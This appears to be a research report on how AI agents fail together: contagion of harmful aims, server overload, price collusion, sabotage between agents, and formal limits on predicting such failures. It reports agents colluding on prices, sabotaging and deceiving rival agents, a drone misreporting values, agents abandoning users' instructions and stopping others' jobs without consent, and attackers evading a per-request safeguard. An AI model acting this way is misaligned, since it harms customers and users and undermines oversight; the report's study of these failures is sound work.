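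Other experiments are less reassuring, partly because they test different routes. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether a model with harmful aims could pass them on to its own later sessions. Across ten models, the later sessions took harmful actions in 58% of runs. The rate ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. As with the self-spreading messages, more harmful aims spread less well.

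Behavior can spread between agents without anyone writing a self-copying message. In simulations by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, 2026), pressure to conform pushed groups of individually well-behaved agents into bad positions, where they stayed. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that ordinary agents became more antisocial after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. Anderson cites work by Weckbecker and colleagues on subliminal associations, which can shift an agent's preferences through a conversation that looks harmless. He expects this kind of influence to be much harder to filter or monitor.

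Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that testing a model before release is not enough if contact with other agents can change its values, because the change could happen well after deployment.

The success of the warning is good evidence that developers can stop messages that contain explicit instructions to copy them, but much weaker evidence that they can stop ordinary mistakes from spreading. The false delivery date at the online shop came with no request to spread it, and the agents repeated it because passing on information was their job. A rule that the checking agent must open the supplier's email would have caught the error, but a warning about suspicious ideas would not have.

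The share of errors that agents accept may also change as developers train them to work in teams. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent helped make them defer to one another during the attack on Hugging Face. If so, after each round of such training, developers would need to measure again how readily agents accept one another's errors.

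## Agents with separate goals that share a resource

Agents can do harm together even when none of them makes a mistake. This can happen when each works for a different person or toward a different goal, and all of them draw on a limited resource, such as computing power, a clinic's appointments or customers' money.

### Five agents on one server

Huang and colleagues, who also tested agents in fixed roles, had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. In each round, every agent asked for 2 to 8 units, and its work improved with the amount it received. Each agent got what it asked for unless the requests totaled more than 20, in which case the server multiplied every request by (20/total)². If all five ask for 4 units, each gets 4, but if all five ask for 8, the total is 40 and each gets 8 × (20/40)², or 2.

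The table shows how many units one agent receives, depending on its own request and on how many of the other four agents request 8 units instead of 4.

| Others asking for 8 | This agent asks for 4 | This agent asks for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| One | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Two | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Three | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| All four | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Asking for 8 is better in every row, so an agent that cares only about its own work doesn't need to guess what the others will do. If all five ask for 8, they reach a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switched back to 4 on its own would drop from 2.0 units to 1.2. But each agent gets half of what it would get if all five asked for 4, and half of the server's capacity is wasted.

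This is an interaction failure by the isolation test, because an agent alone on the server could ask for 8 units and get them. More reliable agents would not help, since an agent that never miscalculated would always ask for 8. A better rule would be for an overloaded server to cut only the part of each request above 4 units, because then no agent could gain by asking for more while the others asked for 4. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue may have faced a similar incentive.

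The instructions in the experiment gave each agent the goal of not overloading the server as well as its own work, so the agents were not purely selfish. Huang and colleagues tried ranking the agent's own work first, ranking the avoidance of overload first, and leaving the two goals unranked. The server lost less capacity when the agent's own work was not ranked first, but none of the three versions prevented overload. Some agents kept their requests high and left it to others to cut back. A cooperative agent cannot prevent overload alone, because if four agents ask for 4 units each and the fifth asks for 8, the total of 24 still overloads the server.

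### Prices that customers pay

On the shared server, the agents themselves lose. In a market, agents can do well together at the expense of people outside the group.

In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents sold identical goods that cost 10 to supply. They could send public messages, and the seller with the lowest price in each round won the sale, with tied sellers splitting the profit. In a single round, any seller can gain by undercutting the others, which should push the price down toward 10. Sellers that expect to meet again have a reason not to undercut. At a price of 15, each earns about 1.67 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 14 earns 4 once, but if the others respond by selling at cost, it earns nothing in later rounds. After two of those rounds, it has earned less than it would have by staying at 15.

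The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose over its ten rounds or stayed at 15 or above. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five when the instructions also recommended thinking about long-term returns, and three of five when they added a patient personality. In one run the sellers opened at 15 and wrote about avoiding price wars. In another, the price went from 12 to 15 as sellers matched one another's increases. With five runs per version, the differences between versions could easily be chance. But none of the instructions mentioned cooperation, so the four cases show that agents can arrive at high prices by themselves.

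Anthropic ran a similar game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but equal prices are weak evidence of it, because sellers with identical costs would also reach the same price under full competition. The margin between price and cost would be better evidence, but Anthropic does not report it.

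It is unclear whether an instruction not to collude would work. Huang and colleagues write that such warnings are often insufficient, but none of the three sets of instructions in their pricing experiment included one. The closest test is the server experiment, where putting the group's interest first helped only partly. A ban might stop agents from agreeing on minimum prices in a private channel, but it would have less effect on the public board, where a seller can copy a rival's published price without making an agreement.

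### How much the group lost

The same study has four more experiments on agents with competing interests, and the group did not clearly lose in all of them.

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, a shared project failed when agents avoided unattractive work. Three agents had five rounds to divide the project's three steps, and the project failed if any step went unclaimed. When two of the steps paid very little for the time they took, all three runs failed, even though the instructions warned that an unclaimed step would mean failure. Each agent waited for another to take the low-paying steps. The agents had been given a reward-seeking personality, which makes the result less surprising.

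In an experiment on capturing a resource, agents A, B and C queued for one processor, which cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Each agent had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. Each started with $180, just enough for the first stage at the low price, and earned $500 for completing that stage. The $500 would not cover the second stage at the high price, because four hours would cost $600. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

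In four of six runs, A moved C ahead of B in the queue, sometimes explaining that it wanted an ally. When promotions were free, C tended to promote A in return, and the two used all 20 cheap hours while B finished nothing. Huang and colleagues count this as a failure, and it was bad for B, but the alliance completed two jobs, the most that 20 hours allow. Without promotions, the three agents' first stages would have taken 18 of the cheap hours, and no agent could have finished its job. When each promotion cost $80, the alliance ended after A and C had each promoted the other once, and only A finished. The fee made it harder for two agents to control the queue, but it also reduced the number of jobs completed.

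A similar complication arises in another experiment, in which two drones explored a grid and only one could see each cell's value. It reported the values to the other drone, which chose first. Both had instructions to maximize the team's score first and their own second. The informed drone misreported 72 of 128 values (56%), usually by making the best cell look worse than the second best. But in the run printed in full, the drones took the two most valuable cells in every round, so the false reports affected only their individual scores. The informed drone's behavior fit its instructions, which ranked the two scores but did not require honesty. Such misreporting could still do harm if people relied on the reports for something other than the score.

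In a bargaining experiment, knowing the most a buyer would pay helped a supplier less than one might expect. The supplier captured at most 56% of the available gain in one price setting and 68% in another, compared with 50% under an even split. The outcome was worse when the supplier knew only that the buyer was desperate and had no alternative. In one of the two settings, the agents then almost never reached a deal, so both sides lost the whole gain.

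### Three agents rewriting one program

Some goals cannot be met together. Anthropic told three copies of a model on a shared machine to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Each copy had four hours and did not know at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the experiment on behavior it had seen in real use and ran it 120 times for each model.

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others', and their attacks grew more aggressive and sometimes more deceptive. This resembles a retry loop, because an agent that found its work undone had new evidence that the others were hostile, and its reaction gave them the same evidence about it.

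Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up, or when all three agreed on a settlement, which Anthropic calls a truce. 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. In many truces, the agents apologized, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in.

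The 98% figure overstates how gentle Mythos 5 was, because some of its agents locked the others out before relenting. Anthropic notes that a more capable model can also take forceful action faster. A truce also doesn't satisfy every user. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest, without any user's agreement, to see which programming language performed best, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust.

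Anthropic suspects that the older models did worse because they rarely considered what the other agents were trying to do. It also says that agents need the judgment to stop and ask a person when their orders conflict. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

Agents can also avoid conflict by working separately. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. They had a common goal, but they had to share a codebase, where a change takes effect only once someone merges it. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were merged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their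 work. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Since every group produced a bad game, the experiment can't show that sharing files led to better work.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

People's requests usually conflict less completely than three orders for three languages. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied requests that compete for a resource but leave room for compromise. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can send messages. They used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, usually with 20 runs of each:

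- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of AI tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers each want a bug fix merged before a release deadline, but the testing machines can't get through all the fixes in time.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine appointments to fit them in.
- A group shares a food order or a trip booking, and one member has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

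The coordinator did better in all four. The table gives results for two models, Claude Opus 5 and then Claude Sonnet 5.

| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team | Most effective remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Share of best possible value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | A lead agent that ranks jobs by value |
| Release deadline | Share of best possible value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | A stated order of priority |
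| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time, moved patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | Stricter booking instructions |
| Group order | Request honored | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate | No ordering with unread messages |

In the token-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action dropped from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. Paliskara and colleagues think this happened because no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. The larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so size may not be the only cause. But adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size, which supports their explanation. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not.

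GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher on total value than other runs of the same scenario, so this measure rewards behavior that the affected users would reasonably object to.

Communication helped in some settings but not all. Without messages, teams sharing a token budget reached 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In comparable runs of the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81%) than with them (70%), though the agents without messages could still read shared patient notes.

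In group orders, messages often arrived too late. The special request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of runs, but that agent had it in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs and 62% of failed Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 46% and 30% for rerunning them unchanged. A lead agent had helped a lot with the token budget, but letting only a lead place the order did no better than a rerun. The lead could still order before reading its messages.

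The clinic's remedy was to instruct agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 teams and 92% for Sonnet 5 teams, well above their coordinators' rates. But the coordinators did not have these instructions, so the result doesn't show that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed coordinator.

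A coordinator isn't always available or welcome. Rival companies, for example, probably wouldn't let one agent see both their budgets. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* points out that developers have built most systems to serve one person, whereas an agent with several users has to manage their private information and conflicting aims. Separate agents already interact in ordinary products, such as DoorDash's shared food carts. Paliskara and colleagues turned 74 of their scenarios into a benchmark, MAMUBench, to test such teams. Running every scenario once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, which makes the full test impractical for many researchers.

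### Interaction, or instructions that nobody reconciled

One could argue that the fault in the rewriting experiment lies with whoever gave the instructions, and that the agents only revealed it. The three orders could not all be carried out, and nobody had compared them beforehand. Human programmers with the same orders would have been stuck too.

The contradictory orders explain why no run could satisfy all three users, but not why the runs ended so differently. Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce, while older models given the same orders seldom did. The contradiction made conflict likely, and the agents' reactions to one another determined how much damage it did. A person who compared the orders beforehand would have prevented both the conflict and the damage.

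*Worse Together* is better evidence of interaction failure, because the coordinator received the same unreconciled requests as the team and had to work out the compromises itself. The comparison also limits how much of the failure can be attributed to interaction. On the token budget, Sonnet 5 teams fell 88 percentage points short of the best possible result, but the Sonnet 5 coordinator fell 68 points short, so dividing the work among agents accounts for only 20 points. For Opus 5, it accounts for 34 of 70. In the clinic, even the difference between the team and the coordinator may have another cause. An agent with a single patient might be reluctant to move a stranger's appointment whatever the other agents did, and Paliskara and colleagues did not test one patient's agent alone.

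Reconciling the agents' instructions would not have helped in the pricing games, because the sellers' goals were already compatible once they stopped undercutting one another. Customers stood to lose but had no agent in the game, so protecting them takes a rule from outside the group.

Within a company, a manager can compare instructions before agents act on them. Strangers whose agents use the same booking system have no shared manager, and each may give a sensible instruction without knowing that the others exist. Often only the operator of the shared system can see all the requests. The operator can limit each agent's share, or refuse an order while messages are unread, without needing every agent to cooperate.

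## Whether such failures are unpredictable or only unpredicted

After an accident, people often say that nobody could have known, which can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the failure was unpredicted, meaning that nobody did predict it. A stronger claim is that it was unforeseeable, meaning that nobody could have predicted it with the knowledge then available. The strongest is that it was unpredictable in principle, meaning that nobody could have predicted it even with complete knowledge of the parts and unlimited time to calculate.

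Showing that a failure was unpredicted, unforeseeable, or unpredictable in principle takes different evidence in each case. One dated memo describing the failure beforehand shows that somebody predicted it. Whether it was foreseeable is harder to settle, because that depends on what a competent analyst could have worked out at the time. Only a proof can show that a failure is unpredictable in principle. Nobody predicted the Mars Polar Lander's failure, but engineers came close to catching it more than once, so it is hard to call it unforeseeable.

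Whether a failure counts as predictable also depends on how specific the prediction must be. An engineer may know that a server can get stuck in a retry loop without knowing when it will happen. Perrow predicted that complex, tightly coupled systems would have accidents, but not the date or sequence of events of any particular one.

### Predictable, but only by simulation

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if it is unpredictable in principle, meaning that nobody could ever deduce the truths about it from truths about its parts. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. None of the accidents described so far is a candidate, because a program's present state and inputs determine what it does next. Chalmers discusses an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users. Nobody wrote that number into the system, but someone who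 knew enough about the program and the machine could work it out.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines a more modest kind of emergence. A state of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rule governing the parts, the starting conditions, and anything that enters from outside, but we can derive it only by simulating the system step by step.

His main example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Under these rules, a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows irregularly, throws off smaller patterns that travel across the grid, and settles down after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knows, the only way to discover that was to run the game.

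Chalmers also uses the term "weak emergence," but for anything that is unexpected given the rules, which depends on who is doing the expecting. Bedau's version doesn't depend on the observer, because even a being with perfect knowledge and a far faster computer would still have to simulate the R pentomino. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that the lack of a shortcut is not enough and that the resulting states must also be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than the full data can capture them.

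A weakly emergent failure is predictable in principle, and sometimes in practice, if a simulation has the right inputs and runs faster than the real system. Even when analysts can't predict a particular failure, they can often predict how frequently such failures will occur. Bedau points out that nobody can generally tell by inspection whether a random Game of Life pattern will soon produce a glider, a small pattern that travels. But anyone can measure how often gliders appear by running many random patterns.

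It is also hard to show that a failure is weakly emergent. Bedau concedes that he knows of no proof that simulation is necessary even for the R pentomino, and relies on experience instead. Calling an accident weakly emergent may mean only that nobody has yet found a way to predict it without simulation. For the retry loop, an engineer could simulate the server second by second, but they only need to multiply the ordinary load by four and compare the result with the server's capacity to find out whether it can stay trapped.

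### Too many combinations to check

If each of ten agents can be in any of 20 states, such as waiting for a reply or editing a file, the group has 20¹⁰ joint states, or about 10 trillion. A computer that checked a million joint states a second would need about 119 days to check them all, or more than three trillion years if there were 20 agents.

When the system has some structure, fewer cases need checking than these totals suggest. If the ten agents are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters, which leaves about 20 million cases. If a failure needs only two agents, checking every pair is enough.

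| What the analyst checks, for ten agents | Cases | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every joint state | 10.24 trillion | 119 days |
| Every joint state, with interchangeable agents | 20,030,010 | 20 seconds |
| Every pair of agents | 18,000 | 0.02 seconds |

Many of the failures above needed only a few parts. The race in the AWS outage appeared in a model with one Planner and two Enactors, and the loss of corrigibility in the advertising firm involved two agents. But checking pairs would miss a failure that needed three agents, and the table assumes that an agent has only 20 states.

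The state of a language-model agent includes all the text it is working from. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a ten-token message could take 10⁵⁰ forms. Most of these differences will not matter, so an analyst can group similar messages, but the grouping may hide one that does. This happened in the translated model of the AWS outage, which merged an Enactor's steps and so could not show the race.

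The number of states a system can be in is a good reason to doubt that anyone has tested them all, but it does little to show that a particular failure was unforeseeable. People foresee most problems without listing every case. For example, a traffic engineer can see that a blind corner needs a stop sign without counting the possible positions of every car in the city.

### What no general procedure can decide

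Computer scientists have proved a stricter limit for programs that communicate. *On Communicating Finite-State Machines* (Brand and Zafiropulo, 1983) models each program as a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for sending and receiving messages. Messages wait in a queue, called a channel, until the other program receives them.

In one of their examples, a user program sends a request to a server program and waits for a reply that the work is done. If the idle server detects a fault in itself, it sends the user an alarm and waits for an acknowledgment. If the request and the alarm cross on the way, the user receives the alarm while waiting for its reply, and the server receives the request while waiting for its acknowledgment. Each program has followed its own rules, but neither has anything further to send, so both wait forever in a deadlock.

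Brand and Zafiropulo report that no general procedure can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a deadlock is possible. The proof relies on channels that can hold any number of messages. Such a channel can serve as the memory of a general-purpose computer, so a procedure that always detected deadlocks could also determine whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing had already shown in the 1930s that no procedure can do that.

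This is the best formal support for the idea that interactions between parts are harder to predict than the parts themselves. Each machine has few enough states that an analyst could check them all, and the question becomes undecidable only when the machines are connected.

But the result depends on how many of the channels are unlimited. If all of them have a maximum length, a program can answer the question by going through every case. A program can also answer it for two machines with only one unlimited channel. With three or more machines, one unlimited channel is enough to rule out a general procedure. Brand and Zafiropulo note that many practical protocols have limited channels, and that every physical channel is limited, although the limit may be too large to help.

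The user and server never have more than one message waiting in each direction. Each program has three states, and each channel is either empty or holds one of two messages, so there are at most 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. A person could find the deadlock by checking them by hand.

An undecidability proof shows that no single method works for every system, but a particular system may still be possible to analyze, and the hard cases may be rare in practice. Designers can avoid some of the difficulty by limiting queue length. For groups of language-model agents, the more immediate obstacle is that nobody has a short, accurate list of an agent's states and rules.

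### Learning that never settles

Chaos also limits prediction, because tiny differences in a chaotic system grow exponentially even though no step is random. If an error doubles at every step, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself after about 20 steps. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in rock-paper-scissors when two players try to raise their average scores by adjusting how often they choose each move. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) explains that in the ordinary game the players' choices cycle around the Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses all three moves equally often. If ties slightly favor one player, some paths become chaotic.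 According to *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), regular and chaotic paths are so finely interwoven that nobody can predict which kind an arbitrary starting point will produce.

In that version of the game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game*, a working paper by the same researchers, reports chaotic transients (behavior that is chaotic only for a time) in games where gains and losses don't cancel.

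Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether such games are unusual. They generated random two-player games with 50 possible moves. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it after each step:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the payoff the move would have earned on average

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). Players with a high α forget quickly, and players with a high β react strongly to small differences in score. The games also differ in how closely the two players' payoffs are related, from direct opposition to no relation.

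In the games Galla and Farmer studied, players who forgot quickly and had nearly opposite interests usually settled on stable strategies. Players with long memories and unrelated payoffs typically kept changing their strategies, often chaotically, as each responded to the other. In one case, a player almost never chose a particular move for long periods, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then used it heavily in bursts. Galla and Farmer conclude that the course of such games is inherently unpredictable, and they conjecture that some games would defeat any method of learning.

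Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to larger groups. They found that when players have unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, learning settles on a single outcome only if α/β is greater than √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718.

| Players | Learning settles if α/β is above |
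|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 11.5 |

As players are added, they must forget faster or react less strongly for the group to settle. In competitive games, the range of conditions that produce unsettled behavior, most of it chaotic, grows roughly with the square root of the number of players. Cooperative games instead tend to develop many stable outcomes, and the starting point determines which one the group reaches.

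The results for large groups come from mathematics rather than simulation, because the games quickly become too big to compute. A game with ten players and ten moves each has 100 billion payoffs. Sanders and colleagues compared their formula with simulations of two to five players, and it matched well for two players with 50 moves each but less closely for five players with four moves each.

Both studies also show that an analyst who knows the players' memory, their sensitivity to payoffs and how far their interests conflict can estimate whether play will settle. Sanders and colleagues compare this with the Reynolds number, which engineers use to judge whether a fluid's flow is likely to be turbulent without predicting every eddy. Such an estimate may be enough for a safety decision, since an operator who knows that prices will swing widely doesn't need to know exactly when.

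It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI agents. The players in these models have random payoffs, follow one fixed learning rule and never talk to one another. Anthropic's pricing agents, by contrast, could talk privately and soon settled on minimum prices.

### Small changes in a committee of agents

Two studies looked for similar sensitivity in language models. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five agents discuss policy choices for 20 rounds. They removed all randomness, so running a committee twice gave identical results. Then they wrote 20 versions of each of 12 scenarios, differing only in wording or formatting. The discussions of these versions diverged over the rounds, and in many scenarios some versions ended in a different decision.

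In the study's baseline, the agents judged each version once without discussion. Their decisions often varied less than they did with discussion, though not in every scenario. The wording therefore had some effect by itself, and discussion tended to increase it. Letting agents see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 reduced the drift in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it.

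The drift was not always fast. In one scenario, Shimao and colleagues repeated identical runs on commercial models, using the setting that should remove most randomness. The fitted growth rates imply that the average distance between runs grew about 1.5 times from round 3 to round 20 when all five agents used the same model, and about five times when they used different ones. The researchers do not claim to have proved that the committees are chaotic.

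In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) traced how a single word can redirect a discussion. They altered a model's internal state as it chose a word, by amounts ranging from zero to the full size of that state. The larger alterations were stress tests, not estimates of ordinary variation. When the model's top two candidate words were nearly tied, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 11.8% of trials. Excluding the largest alteration, which produced more than half of those changes, the rate was 6.0%. When one candidate was far ahead, the text did not change in any of 2,560 trials, even with the largest alteration. The researchers followed 15 of the changed discussions to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, but only three ended in a different decision.

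The researchers selected which changes to follow, so three out of 15 is not a general rate. They also did not test whether a single agent would be just as sensitive on the same problem. Still, both studies suggest that one successful run is weak evidence of what a committee will do next time. An operator could get a better estimate by running many versions of the same request, as Bedau did with gliders, and counting how often the decision changes.

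### Agents that react, and agents nobody knows about

A forecast about agents, unlike one about the weather, can change what it predicts. Suppose agents can send jobs to a server at 9:00 or 10:00, and the operator announces that 80% will choose 9:00. If many agents then switch to 10:00 to avoid the crowd, and only 20% arrive at 9:00, the forecast is wrong because it was announced.

A forecast can still be accurate when agents react to it. If the share of agents that come at 9:00 is always 100% minus the forecast, a forecast of 50% will come true. Identical agents are harder to forecast. If they all avoid 9:00 when the forecast is 50% or more, and all choose it otherwise, every forecast the operator could publish is wrong. The operator could still forecast accurately by keeping the forecast private.

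Agents can also adapt to safeguards. The hackers who split their espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks got around a safeguard that judged each request separately. Testing that safeguard against earlier kinds of attack would have made it look more effective than it was. But adaptation doesn't always succeed. The researchers who wrote self-spreading messages could not refine them enough to get past a short warning.

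Rushby describes a similar problem with making components more autonomous. Autonomy can loosen the coupling between them, but intelligent components may then act against the system's goals. His example is the pilots' actions on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, classifies systems with fixed roles as predictable, and systems with many feedback loops and adaptive agents as chaotic or not predictable at all. He does not prove this, and the fixed-role agents that Huang and colleagues tested were not especially easy to predict.

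The other obstacle is that some participants may be unknown. A company can simulate its own agents, but it may not know which other agents will use a shared booking system, what instructions they have, or whether their developers have just changed the model. Bedau says that predicting an open system would require advance knowledge of everything that enters from outside, which is available only "in principle."

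The strongest reason to call some failures unforeseeable is that some participants are unknown, and no analysis of the available facts can supply the missing facts about them. But predicting a failure does not always require those facts. An analyst could have predicted that the five agents would overload their shared server without knowing who the agents were, as long as they all sought more computing power.

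### Unexpected to whom?

Rushby doubts that emergence explains much about failures, which he thinks are probably just unexpected. He attributes them all to ignorance of what the system should be required to do, how its components can behave or how they can interact.

In his view, a property is emergent only until someone learns to explain it. He uses traffic jams as an example. A jam seems emergent to someone whose model contains only individual cars and their preferred speeds. The same person can explain the jam after adding a rule that fast cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slow ones and have to brake.

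This is a good argument against treating failures as unpredictable in principle. It doesn't show that they were foreseeable, because people can have good reasons for being ignorant. Rushby himself accepts that some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself, and that engineers analyze simplified versions. He concludes that widespread emergent misbehavior "seems inevitable."

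Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, made the observer's surprise part of a test, which they published in 1999. A system passes if it meets three conditions:

- Its designer describes it through local interactions between its components.
- An observer who fully understands that design describes the behavior of the whole in different terms.
- The connection between the two is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

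Simulated wasps that build elaborate nests by following simple local rules pass the test. A robot that follows walls because it both seeks walls and avoids obstacles fails, since an observer can easily work out what it will do. Simulated flocks of birds passed in 1987, but the researchers suggest that the same flocks, with the same rules, no longer pass because computer graphics made them familiar.

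The test can therefore show that a failure surprised a particular observer, but not that it was unforeseeable. By this test, metastable failures became less emergent as engineers learned about them. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) had already mentioned web servers whose load-balancing program might work well until the system was saturated and then degrade badly. They recommend a stringent review of testing for any product that uses an emergent technology. Engineers can expect some kind of surprise without knowing what it will be.

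### Precursors at Three Mile Island

Perrow considered Three Mile Island a normal accident because failures combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputed this in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), arguing that the organizations involved had not acted on clear warnings.

One warning came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. In September 1977, a relief valve there stuck open, and a misleading rise in the water level led operators to cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they closed a backup valve in time. In February 1978, an engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, and asked for new instructions for operators. The plants still had not received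 those instructions when the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake in March 1979.

Perrow's defenders can reply that such warnings stand out only afterward. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the reported outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. This effect, called hindsight bias, also affects accident investigators.

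The engineer wrote the memo a year before the accident, so the warning was not a product of hindsight. Hindsight bias could still affect how much attention people now think the memo deserved. Suppose an organization gets 200 equally serious warnings a year and one of them correctly predicts an accident. Investigators will find that warning afterward, but beforehand each warning had only a one-in-200 chance of being the correct one. A fair judgment would compare the memo with the other warnings the manufacturer received and set aside.

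The memo was unusually specific. It named the operators' mistake and the likely damage, and a similar reactor had just come close to an accident. Hopkins's view that the central sequence was foreseeable is therefore more convincing. Perrow may still be right that nobody could have predicted the exact combination of failures that morning, but the operators needed only an instruction to keep the cooling water on.

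### When a reasonable belief is wrong

Before some accidents, no one wrote such a memo. The sociologist John Downer calls an accident epistemic if it happens because engineers relied on a belief that was reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong. His main example, in *737-Cabriolet* (2011), is a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. The designers had expected a crack in the fuselage to open a small flap that would release the air pressure safely. Instead, many tiny cracks along a joint linked up, and the roof tore away.

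Downer argues that no amount of care would prevent every accident of this kind, because tests and theories always rest on assumptions and nobody can check them all. His argument supports the claim that some failures are unforeseeable with the knowledge available at the time. But it applies to simple parts as well as complex systems, so it does not show that failures from interactions are especially hard to predict. His example is also open to dispute, because US accident investigators blamed the airline's maintenance program for missing the damage, and the aviation regulator had ordered inspections of some of these joints the year before.

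Perrow's accidents may teach engineers little because the same combination is unlikely to happen again, but epistemic accidents reveal a mistaken belief that engineers can correct. For example, an early developer of multi-agent systems might reasonably have assumed that models from two companies would make independent errors. Researchers have since measured how often such models fail together, so a developer who now relies on that assumption without testing it could not call the resulting failure unforeseeable.

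## How well interaction failures can be predicted in advance

Suppose a company has two AI agents, one for support and one for retention, that can each give an unhappy customer up to $25 in credits a quarter. Company policy caps the total at $40. If both agents give the full amount, the customer receives $50, which exceeds the cap even though each agent kept to its own limit.

Anyone who compares the two limits with the cap can predict this. In a larger system, an analyst needs a method for bringing the relevant facts together, and the available methods differ in how well they do that.

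### Searching for hazards on paper

Older methods of hazard analysis begin with parts that fail. In a failure-mode table, an analyst lists every component, how it could fail and the effect of each failure. For the support agent, the entries might be crediting the wrong customer, paying more than $25 and ignoring a valid complaint. The case of the customer with $50 does not appear in the table, because neither agent has failed.

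In fault tree analysis, the analyst works in the other direction, starting with the loss (a customer receiving more than $40) and tracing its possible causes back until they are simple enough to have known probabilities. The tree can include two correct payments that together exceed $40. But analysts normally look for failures at the bottom of the tree, so they would have to think of this cause without help from the method.

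People can also underestimate how often a failure will occur if they assume that the agents' decisions are independent. Suppose each agent gives the full credit to 10% of customers. If the two decisions are independent, 1% of customers will exceed the cap. But a customer who is unhappy enough to complain to one agent may well complain to the other. If half the customers who get the full credit from one agent also get it from the other, 5% will exceed the cap. *An STPA Primer* warns that analysts who consider only direct causes can miss indirect links like this and wrongly assume independence.

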